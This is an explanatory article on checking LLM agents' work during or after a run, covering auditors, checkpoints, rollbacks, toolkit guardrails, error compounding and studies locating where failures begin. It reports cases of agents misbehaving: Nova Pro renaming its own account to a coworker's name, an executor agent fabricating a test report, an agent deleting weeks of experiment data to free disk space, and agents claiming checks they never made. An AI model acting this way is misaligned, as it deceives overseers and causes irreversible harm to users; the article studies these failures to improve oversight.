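# Checking the Work of LLM Agents During a Run or After It: Auditors, Checkpoints and Retries

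## How an LLM agent runs and where its output can be checked

An LLM agent is a large language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line, and reading the results. Companies and researchers give agents jobs that take dozens or hundreds of actions, from repairing software to analysing laboratory data. Agents make mistakes such as misreading pages, inventing results, and carrying on after a tool has failed. A person or a program can look for these mistakes while the agent is working (an in-run check) or after it finishes (an end check). The timing matters because an agent builds on its earlier output and because some of its actions cannot be undone.

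In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested agents inside a simulated software company with its own code server, file store and chat, where language models play the agent's coworkers. In one task, the agent must ask a coworker named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the released log to retrace one attempt at this task by Amazon's Nova Pro model.

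The agent had administrator rights in the chat. Its second browser action opened the user administration page, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner". The directory now listed two users of that name. The agent guessed one address for the repository and one for the company wiki and ran two web searches, none of which worked. It then opened a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, addressed him as Alex, and asked for the repository. After that, it answered all 81 prompts to continue by saying that it was waiting for Alex Turner. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under its new name. Xu and colleagues describe the episode as the renaming of another user, but the log shows that the agent renamed its own account. The run shows one way an agent can fail, but Nova Pro is an old model by now,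 so it is no guide to how often agents fail today.

The harness is the software around the model. It builds the model's input, runs the tools, stores the state of the run, and schedules any checks and retries. In this run the harness was OpenHands, an open-source framework, and nothing in the loop counted identical replies. A step is one turn of the run, which can be a message, a decision, or a tool call with its result. The trajectory is the full record of the steps. In this run it holds 201 events, 98 of which are actions by the agent. Only two of those actions, the renaming and the message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent.

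This agent worked alone, because the simulated colleagues were part of the test environment. In a multi-agent team, several agents divide a task and pass work to one another. Often one agent plans while the others search, write code or run it. A team's trajectory also records which agent took each step.

### Five places for a check

A later check sees more of the run and can undo less of it.

The earliest place to check an agent's output is before an action executes. The checker sees the proposed tool call, its arguments and the history up to that point, but not the result. If it rejects the call, there is nothing to undo. Wang and colleagues name two checks that would have fitted here. One is a rule against changing the user directory in a task that only requires reading it, and the other compares the name in a message with the person on the other end of the conversation. Agent toolkits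 support such rules. In the toolkit described in OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a developer can attach a check to a tool, and the check can allow a call, reject it with a message to the model, or halt the run. These checks have gaps; for example, they do not cover the toolkit's built-in shell tool. The toolkit's separate check on the user's request runs alongside the model by default, so the agent may already have used tools by the time the check flags a problem.

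After a step, the checker can also read the result. In the renamed-account run, that would have been a directory with two Alex Turners and, later, a message header with Mike Chen's name on it. By then the action has taken effect. A harness can restore a local file if it kept a copy, but it cannot recall a message. The check can still save the rest of the run. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check around an auditor, a second language model that reads the work of the first. After every step, the auditor receives the prefix, the part of the trajectory that exists so far, and must either let the run continue or raise an alarm. It should raise the alarm at the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a successful one. This is hard because the auditor must judge the step without knowing how the run will end. Each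 check also requires an extra model call, so a harness may check only every few steps.

In a team of agents, output can also be checked at a third place, the handoff from one agent to another. In a long solo run, the equivalent is the boundary between stages. Wang and colleagues describe a case where a check at the handoff would have helped. HyperAgent, a team of agents, was repairing a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that blocked the other controls on a chart. One agent, the executor, ran a test script that opened an interactive window and printed only a message about fonts. Its report to the planning agent nevertheless listed steps of interaction, concluded that the bug was gone, and added that the output was "just an example". The planner accepted the report, declared the solution tested and ended the task. A checker at the handoff can compare the report with the record of what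 the executor actually ran. It can also send the work back before another agent builds on it, although this doesn't undo any changes the stage made to outside systems.

Developers can easily leave the steps between the first and last agents unchecked without noticing. According to *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's toolkit checks input only for the first agent in a chain and output only for the agent that produces the final answer. Anything passed between them is not checked unless the developer adds checks to the individual tools. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has more hooks, which let users run their own programs before and after a tool call, when a subordinate agent stops, when a task is complete, and when the main agent stops.

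At the end of the run, the checker has the finished result and can read the whole trajectory. It can withhold the result or order a new run, but it cannot reverse side effects and may not even find them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computation. The project passed its outcome check, and the run counted as solved. An end check on the renamed-account run would have returned the right verdict, because the repository was missing, but 22 minutes late. If it tested only for the repository and the server, it would also have missed the changed account.

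The last place to check an agent's output is after delivery, when somebody has begun to use it. The most evidence is available then, because the analyst has complaints, broken systems and the eventual outcome as well as the trajectory. Zhang and colleagues use the term post-hoc failure attribution for examining a run that has already failed and identifying the agent and the step responsible. Wang and colleagues did this for the renamed account and 95 other failed runs. At this point, the only way to undo an effect is to compensate for it with another action, such as a refund or a correction, which can also fail.

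### What a check can get wrong, and what can follow a flag

A check can miss an error by accepting wrong work, or raise a false alarm by flagging sound work. The miss rate is the share of errors that the check accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that it flags. A useless check can still have high accuracy. If an agent gets 95 steps in 100 right, a checker that accepts everything is 95% accurate but misses every error. Wang and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how often a check accepts the errors that their own agent actually makes.

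A flag has no effect until the harness acts on it. The mildest response is to log the flag and let the run continue, which can be sensible when the checker raises many false alarms. The harness can also warn the agent. In OpenAI's toolkit, for example, a check that rejects a tool call can return a message in place of the tool's result, and the agent then decides what to try next.

A retry is a new attempt at a step, a segment or the whole task after a check has failed. Ordinary software routinely retries by sending the same request again, which the receiving service can recognise as a duplicate. But as Wang and colleagues point out, an agent writes its request from scratch each time, so the second request may differ from the first and the service may treat it as new. For example, if a payment went through but its confirmation was lost, a retry could charge the customer twice.

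A checkpoint is a saved state of the run, and a rollback returns the run to a checkpoint and discards what the agent did since. (Xu and colleagues use "checkpoint" differently, for a milestone that earns points in their benchmark.) How much a rollback repairs depends on what the checkpoint contains. If the harness had restored only the agent's memory to the moment before the renaming, the chat server would still have listed two Alex Turners.

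The harness can also stop the run. This abandons the task, but it is better when the next action might do damage, and in the renamed-account run it would have avoided most of the 81 turns. The harness can instead ask a person what to do. In OpenAI's toolkit, it then records the pending tool call without executing it, saves the state, and resumes the same run once the person decides, however long that takes. LangChain's rival toolkit lets the reviewer approve the action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer the agent directly.

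### How small errors compound

Long runs need checks even when an agent is good at each single step. Suppose that every step succeeds with probability 1 − ε, that steps succeed or fail independently of each other, and that nothing repairs an error once it has happened. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability

(1 − ε)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, this falls below one half at 69 steps.

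*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on a task that comes close to its assumptions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to multiply a number by a constant, add another constant, keep the last sixteen digits, and use the result in the next step, for sixteen steps. A wrong digit makes every later result wrong. The researchers had already measured an error rate of 0.049 per step, so the formula predicted a success rate of 0.951 to the sixteenth power, or about 0.45. The model completed 51 chains out of 100, and the difference from the prediction could be due to chance. Even on this task, the model made errors far more often at some points of a chain than at others.

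An auditor's false alarms also accumulate over a run. If an auditor flags 2% of sound steps, independently at each step, a faultless run of 98 steps has about an 86% chance of at least one false alarm. An auditor that may halt the run at any step therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate than one that reads the run once at the end.

Most agent work is less like Zhao and colleagues' chain. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to twenty linked tasks on simulated web services, and measured how often each model passed the same tasks singly. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single tasks, so the formula predicts about 35% for a chain of twenty, but it passed 72.7%. Across all the models, excluding two groups of chains with cells that no model could pass, the prediction was 41.4% and the result was 74.4%. Part of this gap comes from the grading, which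 checks only the last task and the earlier ones that later work depends on, so some intermediate mistakes don't affect the result. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlation, because a model that passes the early tasks in a chain tends to pass the later ones.

For a given number of errors, correlation leaves more runs error-free. If ten errors all fall in two of ten runs, instead of one in each, eight runs are still clean. Errors in real trajectories do cluster in this way. Rahman and colleagues found that a step is 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. Some of that may reflect hard tasks, which produce many errors whether or not one causes the next. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent compounding as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and describes the alternative as a split between runs that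 go well and runs that go badly wrong.

In Rahman and colleagues' data, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Wang and colleagues use a small model with invented rates to show how much recovery can matter. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. After 100 steps, about 10% of runs have avoided final failure if errors are never repaired, compared with about 60% if each step also offers a 25% chance of finding and repairing the error.

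## Why many systems check only the finished result

Repair during a run can make a large difference, yet many systems check an agent's work only once it is finished, partly because of how researchers measure agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designs its software tasks so that a program can score the finished work against clear criteria. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testing one model takes about 1,000 runs, far more than anyone would want to read in full. Human reviewers look for signs of cheating only in runs that a language model, a keyword search or a colleague has flagged.

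Developers also use outcome scores to train models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning (training by reward) has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. This training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

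Benchmarks can't be the whole explanation. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or in a pilot. Fifteen used no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions.

### Why a result is easier to judge than a step

There may be many ways to reach the same testable result. METR notes that agents typically take fewer actions than people on the same task. They often write code in one go where a person would write and revise by trial, and they look up less information. A checker that compared each step with a record of a person's work would flag these differences as errors, but a test of the finished program would not be affected by them.

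When Zhang and colleagues built the training data for their auditor, they decided whether a run had succeeded by comparing its answer with a reference solution. Finding the decisive error in a failed run took much more work. Several model calls each proposed a step, and further calls judged whether the proposed error was real, was substantial, decided the outcome, and was the earliest such error. The researchers kept a label only if a majority of the verifying calls answered yes to all four questions. Even so, their definition of a wrong step depends on the outcome, because a decisive error is one whose correction would have changed the outcome.

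Halfway through a run, there is often nothing to compare the work with. A program may fail its tests only because the agent has rewritten half of the functions and has not reached the others. In many fields, finished work has no quick test either. Pan and colleagues describe coding agents as a rare case, because a compiler and a test suite can check what they produce. One team, whose agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, gets its most informative feedback after the run has ended, when mistakes lead to financial losses or delays for patients.

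Research on agent failures also began with completed runs. Who&When, a dataset that marks the decisive error in each run, contains only failures. Methods built for this kind of data assume that the run failed and try to identify the step that caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues point out that this problem is ill-posed during a run, since nobody knows yet whether the run will fail. A live auditor also needs examples of sound runs, or it can't learn when to let an agent continue. Another method, AgentDebug, also starts after the failure, reading the complete record of the run and supplying corrections that are useful for a retry.

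### What each check costs

Checks during a run use extra tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The simplest live auditor rereads the whole run after every step, so the amount it reads grows with the square of the run's length. For the 98 actions of the renamed-account run, it would read 4,851 steps' worth of text, about 50 times as much as a single reading at the end. The real difference is usually smaller, because providers often charge less for text that a model has already read, and an auditor can limit itself to recent steps.

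*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens checking adds in teams of agents solving coordination problems, such as choosing a leader. When some agents fed false information to the others, unguarded runs used 39,500 tokens on average and scored 0.44. PeerGuard, a method that inspects the agents in every round, nearly doubled the score to 0.84 but used 65,800 tokens, two thirds more. However, the researchers had corrupted these teams on purpose. Without the corruption, unguarded teams scored 0.82 with 26,700 tokens, which leaves an auditor little to improve. How much the extra tokens improve the result therefore depends on how often the agents go wrong.

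Checks also take time. LangChain describes model-based checks as slower and more expensive than fixed rules. OpenAI advises developers to let the agent work while a check runs if speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

Still, cost and delay seem to explain less than one might expect. Pan and colleagues' survey recorded an acceptable response time for 53 deployed systems, and 66% of them could take minutes or longer. Only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time, including teams with voice agents. Teams also said that running their models cost a negligible amount compared with paying the experts who would otherwise do the work. Many of these teams probably have the time and money for a few more checks, if they knew what to check for.

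### What agent toolkits check by default

Toolkits influence practice because developers must do extra work to check anything the toolkit leaves out. Their influence has limits, though. While 61% of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey used an outside framework, 17 of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own.

OpenAI's toolkit runs no such check until the developer adds one. A check attached to an agent covers only the start and end of a chain of agents. Checks on individual tools can cover some of the steps in between, but they don't apply to OpenAI's hosted tools or its built-in tools for operating a computer and editing files. However, OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes a side effect, and to pause for approval before actions such as cancellations, edits and shell commands. For authorised security testing, it recommends comparing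 the target and arguments of each sensitive call with the agreed scope before the call runs, and refusing the call if the reviewer doesn't answer in time.

LangChain lets developers run checks before the agent starts, after it finishes, and around every model call and tool call. Its built-in filter for personal data checks only the user's messages by default. Developers have to turn it on separately for the agent's messages and for tool results. LangChain suggests running quality checks after the agent finishes.

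LangGraph, a related library, represents an agent as a graph of functions called nodes. A developer can put a pause anywhere in these functions, even inside a tool, but has to write it into the code and supply storage for the saved state. LangGraph also has fixed breakpoints before and after nodes, but LangChain intends them for debugging and recommends against using them for human review.

Developers who check only the finished result don't have to guard against the errors that pausing a run can cause. When a paused LangGraph run resumes, the interrupted node starts again from its first line. If the node created a customer record before the pause, it may create a second one afterwards. LangChain therefore advises developers to place side effects after the pause or in a separate node, and to look up prices and stock again after a long wait because they may have changed.

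Some products offer step-level checks more directly. aiXplain's *Inspectors* describes one in which an inspector, either a language model or a function, can read the user's request, each intermediate result or the final answer. A new inspector has no targets until the developer chooses them. None of the six examples on the page is explicitly set to read intermediate results. Four read the final answer, one reads the request, and one uses the preset targets of a ready-made check.

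An inspector can record its criticism and let the run continue, order another attempt, rewrite the content, or stop the run. aiXplain tells developers to start every new inspector in recording mode. It also warns that a stopped run still returns the status "SUCCESS", with the inspector's criticism in the answer field. A program that reads only the status and the answer field would pass the criticism on as the answer.

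Some toolkits also run checks between the initial input and the final output. The software in NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* runs checks before and after every model call, including calls that lead to tool use. The toolkit in Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* lets a developer attach a function to the prompt, to each tool call and its result, and to the final output, and the function can order a retry. The technical means for checking during a run are therefore widely available, but the ready-made checks in these toolkits mostly protect against leaked personal data, forbidden topics and unapproved actions. Developers still have to write their own checks for whether a particular step was correct.

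### What teams with deployed agents do

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025. They received 306 survey responses and based their main results on the 86 that described systems in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so each figure comes from a smaller group.

Thirty-one respondents said how they evaluated their agents, and they could name more than one method. People checked the output in 74% of these systems, a language model acted as judge in 52%, and 42% used fixed rules. The answers don't cover when the checks happened, so they don't show what share of systems check only at the end. The percentages are also rough, because there were so few respondents.

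Some of the teams interviewed check an agent's work after it has finished but before the work takes effect. At one company, an agent recommends how to fix a fault in a live system, and engineers carry out the fix. Two other teams have a model score its confidence in each response, then send the low-confidence responses to experts, along with a random sample of the rest.

The runs were short. Of 60 deployed systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. If an agent takes four steps and then shows its work to someone, there is little difference between a check during the run and a check at the end.

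These figures describe an earlier generation of agents. The leading models at the time of the interviews included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and teams may well have loosened their limits since. The sample also leans towards people in the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence of how teams work and warn against reading them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

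### When an end check is enough

Checking only the finished result is a sound choice if the result is easy to test, the run is short, and the agent does nothing irreversible during it. One of the interviewed teams uses an agent to move code from one system to another. The agent writes and tests its changes in a copy of the real environment, and they go into the real code only after software has verified them, so a mistake during the run wastes some computing time. The team needs the final tests anyway, and checking every step would mostly add overhead.

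Checking only at the end also gives the checker the most complete evidence available before delivery, and one chance to raise a false alarm instead of dozens. It also avoids interrupting agents that would have caught their own mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that about three in ten runs with a mistake in them still solve the task.

The length of the run decides how much a late verdict costs. Suppose that a perfect end check rejects every bad result, that the agent then starts again from the beginning, and that attempts are independent of each other. As before, an attempt of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the error rate per step. The agent then needs 1/(1 − ε)^n attempts on average, and the expected number of steps until the first success is

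n / (1 − ε)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, a ten-step task takes about 11 steps on average, including failed attempts, so starting over adds little work. A 100-step task takes about 273 steps, and a 200-step task takes about 1,490. These numbers are only a guide because real errors cluster, but they show how quickly the extra work from starting over grows as tasks get longer.

A rerun can also be useless when failures cluster on particular tasks. METR reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Checking the finished result and retrying helps only with the last group. On tasks the agent always fails, the developer pays for every attempt without getting a correct result.

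Many teams deliberately set up their agents so that an end check is enough. Of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, six allow their agents only to read data, and three others keep theirs in sandboxes or simulated environments. When an agent writes a plan and an engineer executes it, the irreversible action happens after both the run and the end check. The drawback is that the agent does less of the job. Pan and colleagues describe this as a deliberate trade of capability for control.

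### What weakens the case for waiting

Agents can now take on much longer tasks than those in that survey. METR measures this with a model's time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

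A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails about half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person, which indicates its difficulty, not how long the agent runs. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but a task that takes a person a working week could still keep an agent busy for hours. If the only check comes at the end, the developer learns of each failure after paying for the whole run.

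The exact figures are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's earlier task set had few long tasks, and METR called its results above 16 hours unreliable. The November update added longer tasks.

Whether the horizons apply to ordinary work is also disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, many real assignments are still short enough to check at the end and rerun if they fail. But the comparison also suggests that agents fail at much shorter tasks when the work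 is messy, and messy work is usually harder to test at the end.

METR's own results point to the same problem with testing. In follow-up work, METR found that agents do substantially worse when somebody judges their output as a whole than when a program scores it. The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, Newsroom America reports, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This result matters for end checks because a language model is the obvious judge for work that no program can test.

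Irreversible actions are a more basic problem for end checks, and they can occur in short runs too. An end check could not have restored the weeks of computation that an agent deleted to free disk space. This is why toolkits offer approval for individual irreversible actions, even in systems that check everything else at the end. In LangChain's example, a person must approve sending an email or deleting a database, while searches run automatically.

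A good result does not prove that the steps behind it were good. A later agent might have repaired an earlier agent's mistake, or the grading might have been too lenient. Zhang and colleagues needed examples of sound runs for their auditor, so they threw out any successful run that contained an invalid tool call or a step that a model judged to have strayed from its declared goal.

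## Where errors enter a run and how far they travel

The earlier an agent makes its first serious error, the more of the run an in-run check can save. If agents mostly went wrong in their last few steps, a check at the end would find the damage almost as soon as a check during the run. Several research groups have traced failed runs back to the step where each failure began. In two of the three main collections of these runs, that step usually comes early, well before anything visibly breaks. However, the groups define the step differently, and people who read the same run often disagree about where it is.

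### Ninety-five failed runs by agent teams

Wang and colleagues, who retraced the renamed-account run, also annotated 95 failed runs from two public collections. Of these, 88 come from Who&When, the dataset in which people marked the decisive error of each run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the dataset with 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Magentic-One, whose orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code, produced 58 of those runs. The other 126 came from teams of experts that a manager agent assembled for each question, using a system called CaptainAgent.

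The annotator was Claude, Anthropic's language model. A fresh instance read each run from start to finish and filled in a form with 38 fields, tying every event to a particular step. It had to identify the origin (the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure) and the symptom (the step where the wrong answer came out or the run ended). Wang and colleagues have no agreement figures from human annotators, so nobody knows how often a person would fill in the form the same way.

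The human labels in Who&When allow a partial test. Claude chose the labelled step in 40 of 88 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. An earlier choice isn't necessarily a mistake, because the step labelled as the decisive error sometimes only carries out a plan that was already wrong. The 11 later choices are real disagreements. The researchers checked them by hand and concluded that in most, the agents had repaired the labelled error and a different error had caused the run to fail.

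In the Who&When runs, the median error starts 18% of the way through the run. The median distance from there to the symptom is 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run's length. The step count is low because many of these runs are short, but the longest gap is 126 steps. Misread observations took longer to surface than fabrications (medians of 8.5 and 5 steps), although there were only ten misreadings. Agents usually reported an invented fact within a few turns.

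### How long an error stays hidden

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents on a larger scale, using 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with automatic tests. The runs covered seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses, and 1,184 runs failed. In each failed run, the researchers marked the decisive error (median step 7), the point after which the agent never got back on a correct path (about step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble, if there was one (about step 16). The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

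The time available for a repair is often shorter than it appears from these medians. Measured run by run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery is one step, and 39% of the failed runs have no gap. In 239 runs, the gap was longer than ten steps. These figures describe agents working without outside help. Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable if they saw no correct recovery in it, so an outside warning might still have rescued some of the failed runs.

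In one of them, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page of the site into the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to commit its work. The researchers place the point of no recovery at step 6. A harness that reported the current folder after every command would have exposed the mistake at step 2. Even at step 15, an agent that knew about the mistake could probably have moved the files.

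In 82% of the failed runs, the agent kept going after the point of no recovery. The activity that took the most steps after that point was repairing the wrong problem, which was the main activity in 24% of the failed runs but accounted for 39% of all the steps taken after recovery was no longer possible.

In some kinds of task, errors start later in the run. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. The root error, which they define as the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired, lies a median of 48 steps before the end. Since the median run has 145 steps, a typical root error in this collection seems to fall well past the halfway point, but a lot of work still depends on it. In one travel-planning run, an agent recorded nightly lodging prices as totals for two nights. A later check led to a correction in the food and activities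 budget, but the lodging total stayed wrong to the end.

It is hard to say where an error began. When two people in the same study annotated the same run, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Zhao and colleagues report much better agreement, but their annotators reviewed a draft by Claude Opus 4.6 instead of annotating from scratch, which may have made their answers more similar. The medians in all these studies are therefore rough.

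### What kinds of fault start a failure

In 42% of Wang and colleagues' runs, the error began with a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information to make a better one. Another 26% began with a fabrication, in which an agent stated a fact it had never looked up, reported a check it had never made, or gave a tool a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" and the tool reported success. In 11%, an agent misread or dropped something it had seen. The remaining runs began with faulty coordination between agents (8%), faulty tools or interfaces (7%), defective task descriptions (4%) and, in one case, a problem in the environment. In several CaptainAgent runs, the manager garbled the task or substituted a different one when passing it to its team, so the agents who did the work never saw the real question.

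In 71 of the 95 runs, the fault first affected the information the agents were working from, such as their plan, their list of facts or their interpretation of a web page. A check limited to files and tool calls can't detect such a fault until an agent acts on it. The mix of faults also varies a lot between systems. Fabrications started 39% of CaptainAgent's failures but only 7% of Magentic-One's, so the overall figure of 26% mostly reflects how many runs of each system were sampled.

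Misused information was also the main cause of failure in the coding study by Zhao and colleagues. In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent had ignored, forgotten or misinterpreted something it could have known. In 32.8% it lacked the knowledge or skill, and in 9.4% the cause lay mostly in the environment. The largest single cause, at 30.7%, was an assumption that the agent never tested. One agent, for example, ran a single command to create a shared folder and then, using sudo, a user group, and got an error that sudo was not found. It concluded that it had no permission to create the folder and made one somewhere else. But the shell would have reached sudo only if the first step had succeeded, so the folder already existed, and listing the directory would have shown it.

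The two studies differ on fabrication. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, but 84% of it began at or after the point of no recovery, so it was usually a reaction to failure. The tasks may explain the difference. An agent that answers questions can go wrong by inventing a single fact, while a coding agent has less reason to invent a result until its real attempts have failed. A developer would want to check the sources of facts early in a question-answering run and verify claims of success late in a coding run.

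Tool and format errors look much more important when studies count where runs break down instead of where errors begin. Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFixer*, attribute nearly 38% of task failures in production agent systems to parsing problems, such as output with a missing field that the next program can't read. Wang and colleagues found interface faults at the origin of only 7% of their runs. Differences between the systems probably explain part of the gap, since Mulian and colleagues, who work at IBM, focus on smaller models that companies choose for cost and speed. Counting breakdowns instead of origins may also explain part of it. When Rahman and colleagues classified 6,967 mistakes, invalid actions were the most common type, but most of them followed from an earlier error in reasoning or planning.

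### Evidence that no agent used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had this evidence in its input and did not act on it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of those 60 runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in seven runs.

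In 32 runs, the evidence was already present when the fault entered, so a check at that step could have used it. In the other 36, the evidence appeared later, and only a check that revisited the agent's earlier beliefs could have used it.

These numbers don't show how easily an auditor would have noticed the contradictions. Claude read each complete run knowing that it had failed, whereas an auditor working during a run sees only the work so far and doesn't know the outcome. Wang and colleagues also studied no successful runs, so their results don't show how often sound work contains apparent contradictions.

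Zhao and colleagues found visible error signals at nearly the same rate in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed runs before the point of no recovery. Some of this gap follows from the definitions, because an agent that responds well to an error is more likely to succeed. Still, the comparison suggests that agents in failed runs usually get warnings but often don't respond to them usefully.

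How much a warning helps also depends on the task. Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents often overlooked their own mistakes but recovered because feedback from the environment revealed them. Agents operating a computer noticed their errors more often but had less feedback and stayed stuck.

In Wang and colleagues' sample, a problem was flagged in 29 runs (31%). The agent at fault or its orchestrator flagged it in 17 of these, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in three. In 14 more runs, an agent only voiced doubt, with a remark such as "please verify", and nobody followed it up.

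Agents responded in some way in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses removed the faulty belief or data entirely, and only four removed part of it. Magentic-One's orchestrator, for instance, can detect that its team is stuck in a loop. When it did, it ordered a different action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, and the loop came back in another form.

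### A false test report, step by step

When HyperAgent tried to repair the plotting library Matplotlib, its planning agent accepted an invented test report. The run shows how the evidence against a false claim can disappear. It had seven rounds of planning and six handoffs to other agents, which took 23 tool steps in total. The false claim appeared in the last handoff, but a check could have helped earlier.

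Testing the repair properly required operating the chart's controls. A task contract, which sets the goal, the limits and the required proof before work begins, could have specified a log of the interaction or a program that checked each control.

The next chance to catch the problem came when the executor's test script printed only a message about fonts. A simple rule could have caught it, because the script had produced nothing that could count as a pass. The executor also said that somebody would have to operate the plot by hand. The record was still accurate at that point, and the harness could have asked a person to do this.

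The executor introduced the fabrication in its report. Wang and colleagues suggest tying every claim that something works to a record of the test and having the planner read that record itself. Under this rule, the planner would have rejected the report. An independent judge could also have noticed the mismatch if it had seen the script's output. If it had read only the report, its only clue would have been the closing remark that the output was an example.

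The planner's reply dropped even that clue and stated without qualification that the team had tested the solution. Anyone who read only the planner's messages from then on would have found nothing suspicious. The harness could still have kept the run from ending while a required test was missing. A final check of the code can show whether the repair works, but not whether anyone tested it, so an untested repair that happened to work would pass and the false report would stay in the record.

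### Why a failure label does not identify the cause

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the best-known classification of failures in agent teams, based on 150 runs. It has 14 failure modes in three categories. Five modes concern the system's specification and design, such as failing to follow the task or repeating steps. Six concern misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's input. The last three are stopping too early, verifying too little or not at all, and verifying incorrectly.

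Three people applied the labels quite consistently, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but on only 15 runs. A language model labelled the full dataset of 1,642 runs. MAST also reflects the systems it came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that those systems shared an orchestrator and a workspace, and that failure modes such as loss of the conversation history don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

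A label that describes a failure's symptom doesn't tell a developer where to place a check, because the same symptom can have different origins. Wang and colleagues assigned "incorrect verification" to 44 of their runs and found five kinds of origin behind it. Sixteen runs began with a wrong decision, sixteen with a fabrication, six with a corrupted handoff, four with a misread observation and two with a defective task description. In all of them a verifier approved something it shouldn't have, but the check it needed to make depended on the origin. To catch a fabrication, it had to check the fact's source. After a corrupted handoff, it had to compare the task with the user's original request, because a correct solution to the wrong task passes every other test. Telling the verifier to be more careful would help little if it never saw that request.

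The label can also leave out a verification failure. In the Matplotlib run, the planner accepted a test that never took place, but MAST's annotators labeled the failure as role disobedience and withholding information.

### Which checks would have reached the faults

For each run, Claude also judged which types of control could have detected the fault and acted on the part of the system it affected. Several types could qualify for the same run, but only one could count as the most direct. The table leaves out two types that qualified in fewer than 5% of runs.

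| Control | How it works | Could have reached the fault | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | A model reads evidence that the agent did not use | 74% | 11 runs |
| Task contract | Goal, limits and required proof are fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Re-checking the environment | The harness compares a belief with the real state before the agent acts on it | 43% | 17 runs |
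| Stall rule | The harness stops or escalates a run that makes no progress | 40% | 14 runs |
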